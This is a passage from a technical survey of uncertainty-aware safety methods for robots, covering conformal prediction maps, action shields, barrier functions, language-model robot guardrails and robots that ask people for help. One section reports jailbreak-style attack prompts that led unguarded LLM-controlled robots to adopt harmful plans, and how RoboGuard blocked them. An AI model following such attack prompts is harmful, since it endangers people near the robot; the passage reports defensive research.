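3. Give the cell the label in its set with the largest required distance.
4. Search for a path to the goal that keeps the required distance from every cell, plus 1 m because an object may fill its whole cell.
5. If there is a path, take its first step. If not, explore: move near a cell that still has several possible labels, obeying the same distances, to get a better view of it.

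The robot treats a cell with the set {tree, person, free space} as a person and stays 5 m from its centre. If further measurements reduce the set to {tree}, the required distance falls to 1.5 m, which may open a path that was blocked.

The proof combines coverage with the argument for the pessimistic rule. With probability at least 1 − α, every measured cell's set contains its true label at every step. When this holds, a path that is far enough from each cell for the most demanding label in its set is also far enough for the true label.

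To extend this from safety to reaching the goal, Sundarsingh and colleagues assume that the planner finds a path whenever one exists, and that exploration always shrinks the sets enough for a path to appear eventually. The second assumption is strong, because if a tree hides a possible person from every position at least 5 m away, the robot cannot get the view it needs without breaking its own rule. They suggest that the robot could then lower its target probability until a path appears. But the conformal guarantee is for a target fixed in advance, so a target chosen after seeing the map would need a separate proof.

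### What the calibrated map achieved

The comparison used 61 new environments and two other planners. The top-label planner gives each cell its most likely label. The planner with uncalibrated sets uses the map's probabilities without correcting them, adding labels from the most likely down until their probabilities sum to the target. The results for a 90% target were as follows.

| Planner | Runs with every true label in its set | Mission success | Mean path length |
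|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated sets | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Top label only | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

Both planners used the same pessimistic rule, but the calibrated sets met their coverage target almost exactly, while the uncalibrated sets reached less than half of it. Calibration raised mission success by 20 percentage points and made paths about 8% longer. At a 95% target, the success rates were closer, at 98.4% with calibration and 93.3% without. The planners failed once and four times respectively, which is too few failures to tell which planner is better.

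Most labelling errors did no harm. The top-label planner completed about two thirds of its runs, even though its map was fully correct in only about a tenth of all runs.

The calibrated planner's paths were 47% longer than the top-label planner's. Exploration made up 18.5% of the longer paths, or about 13 m, which is more than half of the difference. The rest came from wider detours, some of which the top-label planner avoided only by driving too close to something.

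Most failures of the two simpler planners involved objects partly hidden behind others. In one run, a person stood half-hidden among trees. The most likely label for the person's cell was "tree", and the uncalibrated set contained only that label. The calibrated set was {tree, person, free space}, so the robot kept its distance. By the time the top-label planner recognised the person, the robot was already too close. Staying cautious until the view improves matters most for labels like "person", which require so much distance that correcting the label late doesn't help.

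The researchers then changed the environments without recalibrating. They placed one to ten trees at random and used dusk or dawn light instead of midday light. Coverage fell from 90% to 80%, below the target, but mission success fell only from 96.7% to 93.4%. The trees mattered more than the light. Success stayed above 90% only because many of the uncovered labels were harmless, which the guarantee does not ensure.

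They also drove a real robot using the calibration from simulation. Its path grew from 24.4 m at a 90% target to 24.9 m at 95% and 25.8 m at 99%. These results show that the planner runs on real hardware and that caution can lengthen the path only slightly in an open area, but they don't measure the success rate. A 99% target also requires at least 99 environments, so 50 are too few.

### A shield over actions

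When the labels in a set call for different actions, a robot cannot simply pick the strictest label. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) handle this case with a shield, a checker that restricts the robot at each step to actions judged safe enough. Their example is an airplane that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway, simulated as a small wheeled robot.

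A neural network estimates the robot's position and heading from the camera image. The position is one of five bands from far left to far right, and the heading is left, straight or right, which gives 15 possible states. At each step, the robot can go straight, turn left or turn right. In the model, it carries out the chosen action 90% of the time and takes each of the other two 5% of the time. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far from the centreline's direction.

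The researchers first build a shield for a robot that always knows its true state. A program calculates σ(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the probability that the robot will fail within the next few steps if it takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is the tolerated risk.

The conformal shield extends this to prediction sets. It allows an action only if the original shield allows it in every state of the set:

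allowed(C) = the actions a with σ(s, a) ≤ λ for every s in C

Suppose the robot knows that it is at the far left of the taxiway but not whether it is heading left or right. If it is heading left, going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning left would turn it too far, so it has to turn right. If it is heading right, turning right would turn it too far. No action is allowed for both headings, so the robot is in a stuck state. If it knew its heading, it would have a reasonable action to take.

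A designer has to decide what the robot does in a stuck state. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another image, stopping or alerting a person, but in their analysis the run ends there. This may understate how well the shield would work, because another image a moment later might give a smaller set.

### Coverage, failures and stuck states

The researchers calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing a run of up to 30 steps, with coverage of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage made failure less likely, but it made getting stuck more likely because it produced larger sets, which leave fewer actions that suit every member. At 95%, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than one whose shield used only the single best estimate. At the two higher levels, it got stuck so often that it usually completed fewer.

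Lowering the tolerated risk λ from 0.3 to 0.1 also rules out actions. At 95% coverage, this reduced failures and added few stuck states, but with larger sets it mostly added stuck states.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) gives exact figures from a later test of the same shield. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed actions, and the shield either accepted each one or replaced it with a random allowed action. Each run lasted up to 20 steps.

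| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Belief-based | 47% | 15% | 38% |

A 75% failure rate is compatible with 95% coverage, because the coverage applies to each image separately and a run can have 20 images. Slips cause further failures.

Raising coverage to 99.5% cut the failure rate to a sixth, largely by ending runs early. Only 14.5% of runs did not get stuck, and most of those failed. This is still a great improvement for an airplane that can stop safely and call for help, since getting stuck causes a delay and a failure may be much worse. The benefit is doubtful if the vehicle cannot stop safely.

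The belief-based shield in the last row keeps a running probability for each state, based on all earlier images and actions. It allows an action if the states in which the action is acceptable have a total probability of at least 95%. A state with a probability of one in ten thousand cannot block an action, whereas in a prediction set it would count as much as any other member. This shield completed more runs than the conformal shield at either level, but it failed almost four times as often as the conformal shield at 99.5% coverage. According to Scarbro and Mangal, the conformal shield often gets stuck because it uses neither history nor probability.

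### Why the shield has no proven guarantee

The conformal shield was meant to have a provable local guarantee: whenever it allows an action, σ for the true state and that action is at most λ, with probability at least 1 − α. Even this guarantee would be optimistic about safety, because the definition of σ assumes that the robot makes the best possible choices after the action and perceives its state perfectly from then on.

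The proof would be easy if the calibration images came from the situations the shielded robot meets. In Scarbro and colleagues' analysis, the images come from an unshielded robot acting at random. The shield changes which states the robot visits, causing closed-loop distribution shift. The researchers propose collecting new data with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

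Calibrating each of the 15 states separately, as in class-by-class calibration of labels, could remove much of the problem. Coverage would then hold within each state however often the robot visited it, provided that images from that state looked the same as they did during calibration. At 99.5% coverage, a finite threshold requires at least 199 images per state, or nearly 3,000 in all, but the study had about 825 for calibration. Scarbro and Mangal apply the same principle in their own shields by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state, because a change of controller does not alter those rates.

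Stuck states create another gap because coverage averages over all images, but the robot acts only on those whose sets leave it an allowed action. Those sets tend to be small, and small sets are more likely to miss the truth. Suppose 5% of sets are wrong and the shield allows an action for only half of all images. If every wrong set is in that half, 10% of the robot's actions rest on a wrong set. A proof of the local guarantee would have to control the error rate among the images on which the robot acts.

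For a robot with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues do prove a guarantee for whole runs. If the robot starts in a state with an allowed action and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Each step keeps the robot safe with probability at least 1 − λ, and these probabilities multiply. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. No tighter bound holds in general, because a robot with an independent 10% risk of failing at each step reaches this one exactly.

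To bring the bound down to 5% over 30 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0017 (0.17%). The taxiing model would exceed that limit even from the centre of the taxiway, facing straight ahead. If the robot chooses to go straight, it has a 10% chance of slipping into a turn. Whatever it does next, it has at least a 5% chance of turning further the same way, which counts as failure. The risk is therefore at least 0.5%, so the shield would allow no action at the start. Over long runs, a designer who uses this shield has to accept either a weak bound or a robot that cannot move.

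Scarbro and Mangal prove a safety bound for imperfect perception, using a more conservative version of the belief-based shield. This bound decays in the same way. When each action must be acceptable with probability at least 95%, it guarantees safety in only 36% of 20-step runs. In their main taxiing test, the robot avoided failure in 66% of runs.

### Sets of states in continuous control

Many robots adjust their speed and direction continuously instead of choosing from a short list of actions. A common safety checker for them uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The checker allows only commands for which

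dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. The value of h may then fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a robot that starts inside the region never leaves it.

For a robot driving towards an obstacle, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus a required clearance of 0.5 m. If κ is 1 per second, the condition limits the speed in metres per second to the value of h in metres. At a distance of 2 m, the limit is 1.5 m/s.

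This calculation requires the true distance, but perception supplies only an estimate. Conformal prediction can turn the estimate into a region that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and the pessimistic rule requires the condition to hold for every state in that region. If the estimated distance is 2 m and the calibrated error is at most 0.3 m, the obstacle may be only 1.7 m away, so the limit falls to 1.2 m/s. The controller uses the region many times a second, so the region has to contain the true state throughout the run. Scarbro and colleagues cite a 2023 controller by Yang, Pappas, Mangharam and Lindemann that combines barrier functions with conformal bounds that hold simultaneously at all times.

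Stuck states can occur here too. A very narrow robot between two obstacles 1.4 m apart can keep 0.5 m from both if it knows its position exactly. With a possible error of 0.3 m, it must stay an estimated 0.8 m from each, which would require a gap of at least 1.6 m. Near the middle, the condition for the left obstacle requires it to move right and the condition for the right obstacle requires it to move left, so no command satisfies both.

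## How guardrails for language-model-controlled robots use perception confidence

When a language model controls a robot, it turns instructions in ordinary words, such as "inspect the laboratory", into a plan with steps like "go to the hall". Designers can't list in advance every way such a plan might be unsafe, so they add a safety checker called a guardrail. The guardrail applies a few general rules to a description of the scene to work out specific constraints, then tests the plan against them.

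*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail called RoboGuard. Its rules require the robot to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, its mapping software maintains a semantic graph of the regions and objects found so far and the links between them. A second language model reads the graph and writes constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter region 4". This model never sees the user's instructions, so users can't manipulate it through them. A program turns the constraints into a state machine and uses it to check the robot's plan. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with one that satisfies the constraints.

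In simulation, the most effective attack prompts made the unguarded robot adopt a harmful plan in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could see the guardrail's internal state, and it blocked none of the safe tasks.

### Which guardrails trust the scene description

RoboGuard's final plan is proven to always satisfy the constraints, but the proof takes the constraints as given, and they depend on the graph. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate world model as a limitation. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The graph initially contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint about them and let the robot explore. Once the mapper added a person, RoboGuard wrote the constraint and stopped the approach. If the mapper had labelled the person a coat stand, nothing in the graph would have prompted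 RoboGuard to write that constraint.

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) presents RuleGraph, a guardrail that also assumes its description of the scene is accurate. RuleGraph splits a long instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones and plans the rest. On two benchmarks, it blocked every attack and completed the legitimate tasks in 98.6% and 83.5% of cases. But it derives its rules from a symbolic list of what is in the room, so it has no rule for a knife missing from that list. *GARV* does not model perception errors either.

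Other systems pass perception uncertainty on to later steps. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) uses conformal prediction to calibrate the model's confidence in its perception. It separately estimates whether the plan meets the task's requirements, because a model can perceive a scene correctly and still plan badly. *CoSMO* (2026) builds a conformal map in which the required clearance depends on the label, much as in the work of Sundarsingh and colleagues, but its labels come from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images.

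*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) extends this to future events. In its example, a vision-language model detects a loose ceiling fixture and predicts that it may fall within eight seconds. A motion model calculates the region where the fixture would go, and the system enlarges that region to allow for the fixture's shape and a calibrated error. A filter then changes the robot's command if the robot's backup manoeuvre would no longer keep it clear of the enlarged region.

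### How CORE infers rules from images

CORE, a later system from RoboGuard's developers, needs neither a map nor a list of hazards in advance. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* describes its steps.

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and names the objects and surfaces that matter for safety. It then marks regions as safe or unsafe using four terms: on a surface, near an object, around a hazard, or between the members of a row. It might mark the floor as safe, and the area around a wet-floor sign or between traffic cones as unsafe.
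2. A segmentation network finds the pixels that belong to each region.
3. Depth measurements project these pixels onto a floor grid with cells 0.2 m wide. Each cell counts its safe and unsafe observations and is safe if at least half of them are safe.
4. A control barrier function keeps the robot inside the safe cells, changing its commands as little as possible.

CORE does not calibrate the share of safe observations in a cell, although this share has the form of a probability. The robot may enter a cell with 51 safe and 49 unsafe observations as freely as one with 100 safe observations, whereas the pessimistic rule would close the first cell. CORE instead accounts for uncertainty by limiting the robot's speed based on how often the vision-language model misses a hazard.

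### From repeated observations to a safe journey

The theorem behind this limit uses a detection probability m, the chance that one new observation reveals an unsafe region, as a function of the region's position relative to the robot. Let r be the distance to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not yet detected, and let ℓ be a positive constant. The danger score

ℓ / (r + ℓ)

is 1 when the robot enters an undetected unsafe region and close to 0 when every such region is far away. (The paper multiplies the score by another constant, which cancels out.) An observation that finds nothing makes a nearby hazard less likely, so it lowers the expected score. Driving on can raise it again.

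The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region, and reserves part of it, γ, for scenes in which the model cannot recognise the hazard at all. If the robot makes enough observations to keep the expected score at or below δ − γ, the theorem guarantees that the probability of entering an unsafe region at any point in the journey is at most δ.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which applies to a quantity that is never negative and whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is at most α. A score that starts at δ − γ must grow by a factor of 1/(δ − γ) to reach 1, so the chance of this is at most δ − γ. Adding γ for the unrecognisable scenes gives δ. Unlike the bound for the conformal shield, this one does not weaken as the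 journey gets longer. It requires that the score is never expected to rise from one step to the next, and the paper relies on its limits on the robot's motion to ensure this. A low average score at each step would not be enough, because small separate risks could add up.

To calculate a speed limit, the researchers assume that the robot drives straight at a hazard 4 m away. At 0.35 m/s this takes about 11 seconds, enough for three 3-second observations. The vision-language model correctly identified unsafe regions 85% of the time on 100 test images, and the researchers used a cautious estimate of 75%. Three independent observations would then all miss the hazard with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. After adding the risk from late detections, they obtained a guarantee that the robot completes 90% of journeys safely.

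The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent. A model that fails to recognise a sign will probably fail again three seconds later. The paper acknowledges that if all the misses came from scenes that the model always misinterprets, further observations would not help and the guarantee would fall to 75%. The main text reserves a third of the tolerated risk for such scenes, but the appendix calculates the certificate with γ = 0.

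The independence assumption would even favour a less accurate model. A smaller version identified 67% of unsafe regions but took 2.2 seconds, compared with 4.1 for the larger one. On the same approach, the smaller model would get five observations and have a 0.4% chance of missing the hazard every time, while the larger one would get two and have a 2.3% chance.

Two other inputs to the calculation don't match the actual robot. The vision-language model's measured response time was about 4.4 seconds, which leaves time for two observations instead of three and raises the chance of missing the hazard in every observation from 1.6% to 6.3%. The certificate also treats detection as about equally likely at any distance up to 4 m, but CORE discards measurements closer than 3 m because nearby obstacles block the camera's view. A hazard that first appears 2 m away, around a corner, would stay off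 the map while the robot was that close. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that CORE identifies every unsafe region before the robot enters it.

### CORE's results

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's controller tried to drive somewhere unsafe, such as past a line of cones or too close to a forklift. In the other half, the route was safe and the guardrail was supposed to allow it.

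| Guardrail | Safe runs handled correctly | Unsafe runs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CORE with the true rules supplied | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written before deployment | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

Reading the rules from the scene clearly matters, since the third guardrail used the same controller as CORE and differed only in where its rules came from. The results support the 90% guarantee much less strongly. CORE succeeded in 28 of 30 unsafe runs, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 78% to 99%. On a real four-legged robot, it succeeded in 13 of 15 runs.

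In simulation, CORE sometimes failed because the model recognised a hazard too late. In one run, the model listed a bin and a table but left out a clearly visible wet-floor sign, which it found in the other four runs of that task. On the real robot, most failures came from missed objects or misplaced constraints.

CORE assumes an average error rate for the vision-language model and does not estimate how uncertain the model is about each image. A blurred image therefore counts as much as a sharp one towards the three observations.

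### Why confidence is a poor measure of hazard

A robot could keep further from objects that it detects with less confidence, but data from *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) show what can go wrong. The paper's system controls a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. A vision-language model describes the scene, a language model suggests an action, and a separate program calculates every position that each robot could reach in the next 1.5 seconds. The program approves the action only if those positions avoid the obstacles and the other robot, and stay on floor marked as safe.

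The system made 973 detections during 65 seconds of operation. For 89 of them (9.1%), the vision-language model gave no usable confidence. The researchers treated these as maximally uncertain, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles from the map.

| Object | Detections | Mean confidence | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 456 | 0.87 | 0.91 m |
| Chair | 404 | 0.84 | 3.19 m |
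| Cabinet | 113 | 0.61 | 1.00 m |

If the robot added a margin of 1 m × (1 − confidence) around each object, cabinets would get 39 cm on average and people only 13 cm, although people were the closest objects and the only ones that could step into the robot's path. The model was most confident about people because it recognised them easily. Its confidence measured how sure it was of the label, not how badly a collision would hurt the person or where they would move next.

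Better calibration would not solve this problem. Even if the model were right about exactly 87% of the objects it called people, the formula would still give people the smallest margin. Sundarsingh and colleagues' map avoids the problem because it uses uncertainty only to determine which labels the robot must allow for. Greater confidence that an object is a person therefore never reduces the required clearance.

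Dwedar and colleagues also compared confidence with a risk score that their system calculated in each cycle. The lowest confidence in a cycle explained about 9% of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle explained about 37%. Higher confidence went with higher risk, probably because people were both easy to recognise and close to the robot.

These percentages are weak evidence about robots in general. The system recorded 30 cycles a second, so the 973 detections are mostly near-identical views of a few people, chairs and cabinets. The risk score is also the system's own estimate, not a record of collisions, and if that estimate depends on distance, some of its correlation with distance is automatic. The researchers planned tests with different margins but have not reported the results. Mei and colleagues' robot provides more direct evidence against relying on confidence.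 When the detector's confidence set the margins, the robot's map was wrong at some point in most rooms.

Dwedar and colleagues set the margin by adding allowances for the robot's size, errors in its position, perception errors, delay and unmodelled effects. The perception allowance grows when confidence is low or when the system is unsure where on the floor the object stands. This handles errors in the object's position better than using confidence alone. However, none of the five allowances depends on the type of object, so a person and a cabinet seen equally well get the same margin.

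### The case for separate gates

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues that no single checker can handle hazards of both meaning and motion. A collision filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that could judge this is too slow to prevent a collision. In CORE, for example, the vision-language model took 4.4 seconds and the motion filter took 0.04 seconds.

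The paper proposes a monitoring layer and two gates. The monitoring layer checks the outputs of perception, planning and control, for example by comparing the camera's results with another sensor. The decision gate can reject a plan or ask the user to clarify it. The action gate adjusts or blocks motor commands just before the robot carries them out, and nothing can bypass it.

In two of 14 tests with *GARV*, RoboGuard approved a plan that led the robot through a forbidden construction area. RoboGuard had the correct map and constraint, but it approved the plans because they named only the laboratory. A check on the route itself would have caught both plans.

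If the monitoring layer outputs a region that may contain a person, such as a prediction set of positions, the action gate can keep the robot out of that region and leave the rest of the room open. A single risk score doesn't show where the person might be, so the gate can only apply stricter limits everywhere.

Separate gates can make a robot too cautious if each applies its strictest standard independently. The paper's example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop, still holding the pan. If the gates work together, the action gate first checks whether the robot can keep the pan 1 m from the child, instead of the 0.3 m required to avoid collisions alone. If the robot can, the decision gate lets it continue. The extra distance is required because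 the pan is hot and does not depend on how confidently the robot recognised the child.

This is a design argument with no experiments to support it. It also depends on the checks failing independently. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to ensure when the guardrail itself uses a large pretrained model, because such models often share training data with the model they check and may make the same mistakes.

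### Hazards that uncertainty does not reveal

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that uncertainty alone is unlikely to reveal every dangerous situation. A robot can be fully and justifiably confident that it sees a blueberry and a one-year-old child, and still create a choking risk by handing over the blueberry uncut. It also cannot be uncertain about something it has no way to sense, such as the smell of spoiled milk.

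Dwedar and colleagues tested a case of this kind at the top of a staircase. For 12 seconds, the system had no obstacle to avoid, so it had no detection confidence to check. A checker that looked only for collisions would have approved all 3,249 candidate paths, but the system rejected every one because they left the floor it had marked as safe to walk on.

Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that hands control to a person whenever it is unsure can overwhelm its operators and slow the work. Across all its tests, Dwedar and colleagues' system withheld motion in 60% of cycles and changed its decision 31 times in 65 seconds. It could change its decision this often because it waited or looked for another path instead of asking a person. An operator asked to settle each change would have had about two seconds per decision.

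## Asking a person when more than one answer remains

The pessimistic rule requires an action that is acceptable whichever member of the prediction set is true, and sometimes there is none. For example, a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may find a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. No action is acceptable for both possible meanings, but a person could quickly say which bowl to use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method in which the robot acts if the prediction set contains exactly one option and otherwise asks a person.

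### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo plans with a language model, which receives the user's instruction and a list of the objects in the scene as text.

1. The model writes four different actions that could come next. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels the options A to E in random order.
2. KnowNo asks the model for the letter of the correct option and records the probability of each letter.
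3. Split conformal prediction keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. The threshold q comes from calibration scenarios with known correct options.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person picks the correct option from the set, or stops the robot if the correct option is missing.

KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a sentence shrinks with every extra word, so long options would look unlikely regardless of their content. In a simulated task whose options varied widely in length, the robot asked for help 100% of the time when the researchers scored whole sentences and 79% of the time when they scored letters.

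Suppose that q is 0.80, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.20 to stay in the set. For the two bowls, the model might give these probabilities:

| Option | Probability | In the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 | yes |
| An option not listed here | 0.08 | no |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.05 | no |
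| Put the apple in the microwave | 0.03 | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. The question matters because a metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

If the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action, the task fails only when the set leaves out the correct option, which happens with probability at most α. Such a miss is more dangerous when the set contains only one option, because the robot acts on it without anyone checking. With two or more options, the person sees them and can stop the robot.

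As with the conformal shield, the tolerated errors may fall mostly in the cases where the robot acts without asking. In one of the simulated tasks, with a target of 85%, the robot acted alone 31% of the time, so nearly half of its unaided actions could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

In one of the paper's examples, the set contained only one answer, which was right by luck. A user asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, without saying which of two drawers. The set contained only the top drawer, which was the one the user meant. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the set would have been the same, and the robot would have used the wrong drawer without asking.

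### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, each action changes what the robot meets next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore uses whole tasks as calibration cases, much as PwC uses whole rooms. The score of a task comes from its weakest step:

s = 1 − min over steps t of p(correct option at step t)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.25 to the correct options in a three-step task, the task's score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Calibrating with one score per task is called sequence-level calibration.

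The robot can apply the same cut-off of 1 − q at each step without seeing future steps, because the lowest probability in the sequence is at least 1 − q exactly when every probability in it is. With probability at least 1 − α, every set in the task then contains the correct option.

Sequence-level calibration also deals with closed-loop distribution shift. The calibration sequences record what the robot meets when all its earlier actions were correct. The robot stays in such situations as long as each set contains the correct option and the person picks it. The first set that omits the correct option takes the robot out of them, but the task then already counts as a failure, so later steps cannot make the bound worse. This argument assumes the person answers correctly, because a wrong answer would take the robot off the correct path even if every set contained the correct option.

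The requirement is stricter when several options are acceptable, such as when a user would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite. KnowNo then calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability. The multi-step proof holds only if the person chooses the acceptable option that the model ranked highest, so KnowNo shows the options in order of probability.

### How often the robots asked

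Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios with the same Beta correction as PwC. Labelling the scenarios took about four hours for multi-step tasks.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls following instructions that were vague about an object's name ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl", when the user had one side in mind). KnowNo came closer overall to the target success rate of 85% than five alternatives did. One alternative, which asked the language model directly which options might be correct, completed only 35% of tasks with vague positions. At this target, KnowNo's help rate was 18% for vague names, 69% for vague positions and 79% for vague numbers.

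The tests on real robots compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which builds uncalibrated sets the same way as the planner in Sundarsingh and colleagues' comparison. The researchers tuned the total probability each set had to reach so that both methods produced correct plans equally often in simulation, then compared how often the robots asked for help with each method. One robot sorted toy food by a simulated user's tastes, which it only partly knew. Another did single-step jobs in an office kitchen.

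| Task and target | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

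Asking nearly doubled the share of sorting tasks that the robot completed, and calibration cut the help rate by 14 percentage points in both settings. The robot still needed a person at some point in 92% of its sorting tasks. The researchers had made many instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary household use. A better language model would ask less often when the difficulty is a gap in its own knowledge, but no model can work out which drawer a user means if the user has given no clue. With GPT-3.5, a model that favoured some letters over others, the planner still exceeded the 85% target in the kitchen tasks, but its help rate rose to 86%. Fine-tuning the model, as in *CoFineLLM* (2025), can also reduce how often it asks.

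The kitchen robot's plans were correct often enough to meet its target, but it completed only 76% of tasks because its arm carried out only about 86% of actions successfully. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) include the robot's abilities in the calibration. Their system samples several motions from the robot's control policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If one motion remains in the set, the robot performs it. If several options remain, the robot asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct the motion, and the system learns from the correction.

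Their calibration also uses the least likely of the suitable options, whereas KnowNo uses the most likely. When an instruction fits both drawers, a set counts as covered only if it contains both, so the robot asks instead of guessing.

### When the list of objects is wrong

KnowNo calibrates uncertainty about what to do given a text description of the scene, but not uncertainty about the description itself. Its guarantee holds only if the text describes the objects correctly. Ren and colleagues call this the primary limitation of their work, along with the assumption that the robot can carry out its plans. They leave perception uncertainty to future work.

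Suppose the detector misses the plastic bowl and labels the metal one "plastic bowl". The language model then receives a description of a counter with one plastic bowl and an apple. This error removes the ambiguity that would have led the robot to ask a question, so the model might give "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" a probability of 0.95. The set then contains only that action, and the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

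The experiments did not test this case. For difficult jobs such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers assumed that the robot knew where the objects were. In the food-sorting task, the detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers did not put such items in the same scenario. The simulated user liked peanut butter and disliked meat patties, and the language model's instructions explicitly included the preference for peanut butter. If the detector had labelled a patty "peanut butter", those instructions would have supported a confident answer, and the robot would have put the patty on the plate for liked food.

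Conformal prediction could take such errors into account if the calibration scenarios contained them. The engineers would run the real detector in each scenario and record the action that was correct for the real objects. When the detector's list was wrong, the correct answer would often be "an option not listed here", to which the model would assign a very low probability, so the score would be close to 1. As with the objects that PwC's detector misses, frequent errors would raise the threshold until the robot asked all the time, and rarer ones would count towards the tolerated failures. The overall rate would be accurate in either case, but a single remaining answer based on a wrong list would look the same as one based on a correct list. KnowNo's calibration scenarios came from randomly combined objects, goals and instructions, so they contained no detector errors.

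### Looking again

A robot that is unsure about the scene can often find out more without asking a person. Sundarsingh and colleagues' robot, for example, moves to get a better view of map cells that still have several possible labels. *Explore until Confident* (2024), a follow-up to KnowNo, applies the idea to a robot that answers questions about a building. The robot uses the size of its set of possible answers to decide whether to keep exploring.

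Most of the images a robot collects along the way have nothing to do with the question. If the question is whether the oven is on, the vision-language model may confidently answer "no" while the robot is still in the hallway. The method therefore weights the model's confidence in each answer by how relevant the image is, so this answer counts for little.

If a robot stops looking as soon as only one answer remains, each new view gives it another chance to stop with a wrong answer. Repeated looking therefore needs calibration over the whole search, as with PwC's combined views.

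A robot can also use an empty set as a signal. In *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed. A vision-language model scores each collision-free move by how promising it looks, and the robot takes the best move above a calibrated cut-off. If no move passes, the set is empty, and the robot turns back and tries another branch. To set the cut-off, the researchers ran 500 practice searches. For each search, they found the successful path whose weakest move had the highest score, and they calibrated on that weakest score.

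With a target of 70%, the robot kept moves that scored at least 0.06. In 200 simulated searches, it found the object 86% of the time, compared with 81% for a robot that always took the highest-scoring move, and it travelled 29 m on average instead of 35 m. On a real robot, success rose from 16 to 20 out of 24 trials. Both robots exceeded 70% in simulation, so the results are better evidence for dropping unpromising moves early than for the guarantee. The guarantee covers reaching the object only if the robot has enough steps to explore every branch it kept. It also assumes that the practice searches resemble the new ones, but the researchers calibrated the real robot entirely in simulation.

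### Reasoning for longer

*CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prediction set to decide when a robot's language model should reason step by step. This robot also searches for objects. When it sees an unusual object that is not in its stored table, it asks a small on-board model whether the target is likely to be close to that object in the same room. The model gives probabilities for "yes" and "no". If the prediction set contains exactly one answer, the robot uses that answer. Otherwise, the same model reasons step by step before answering.

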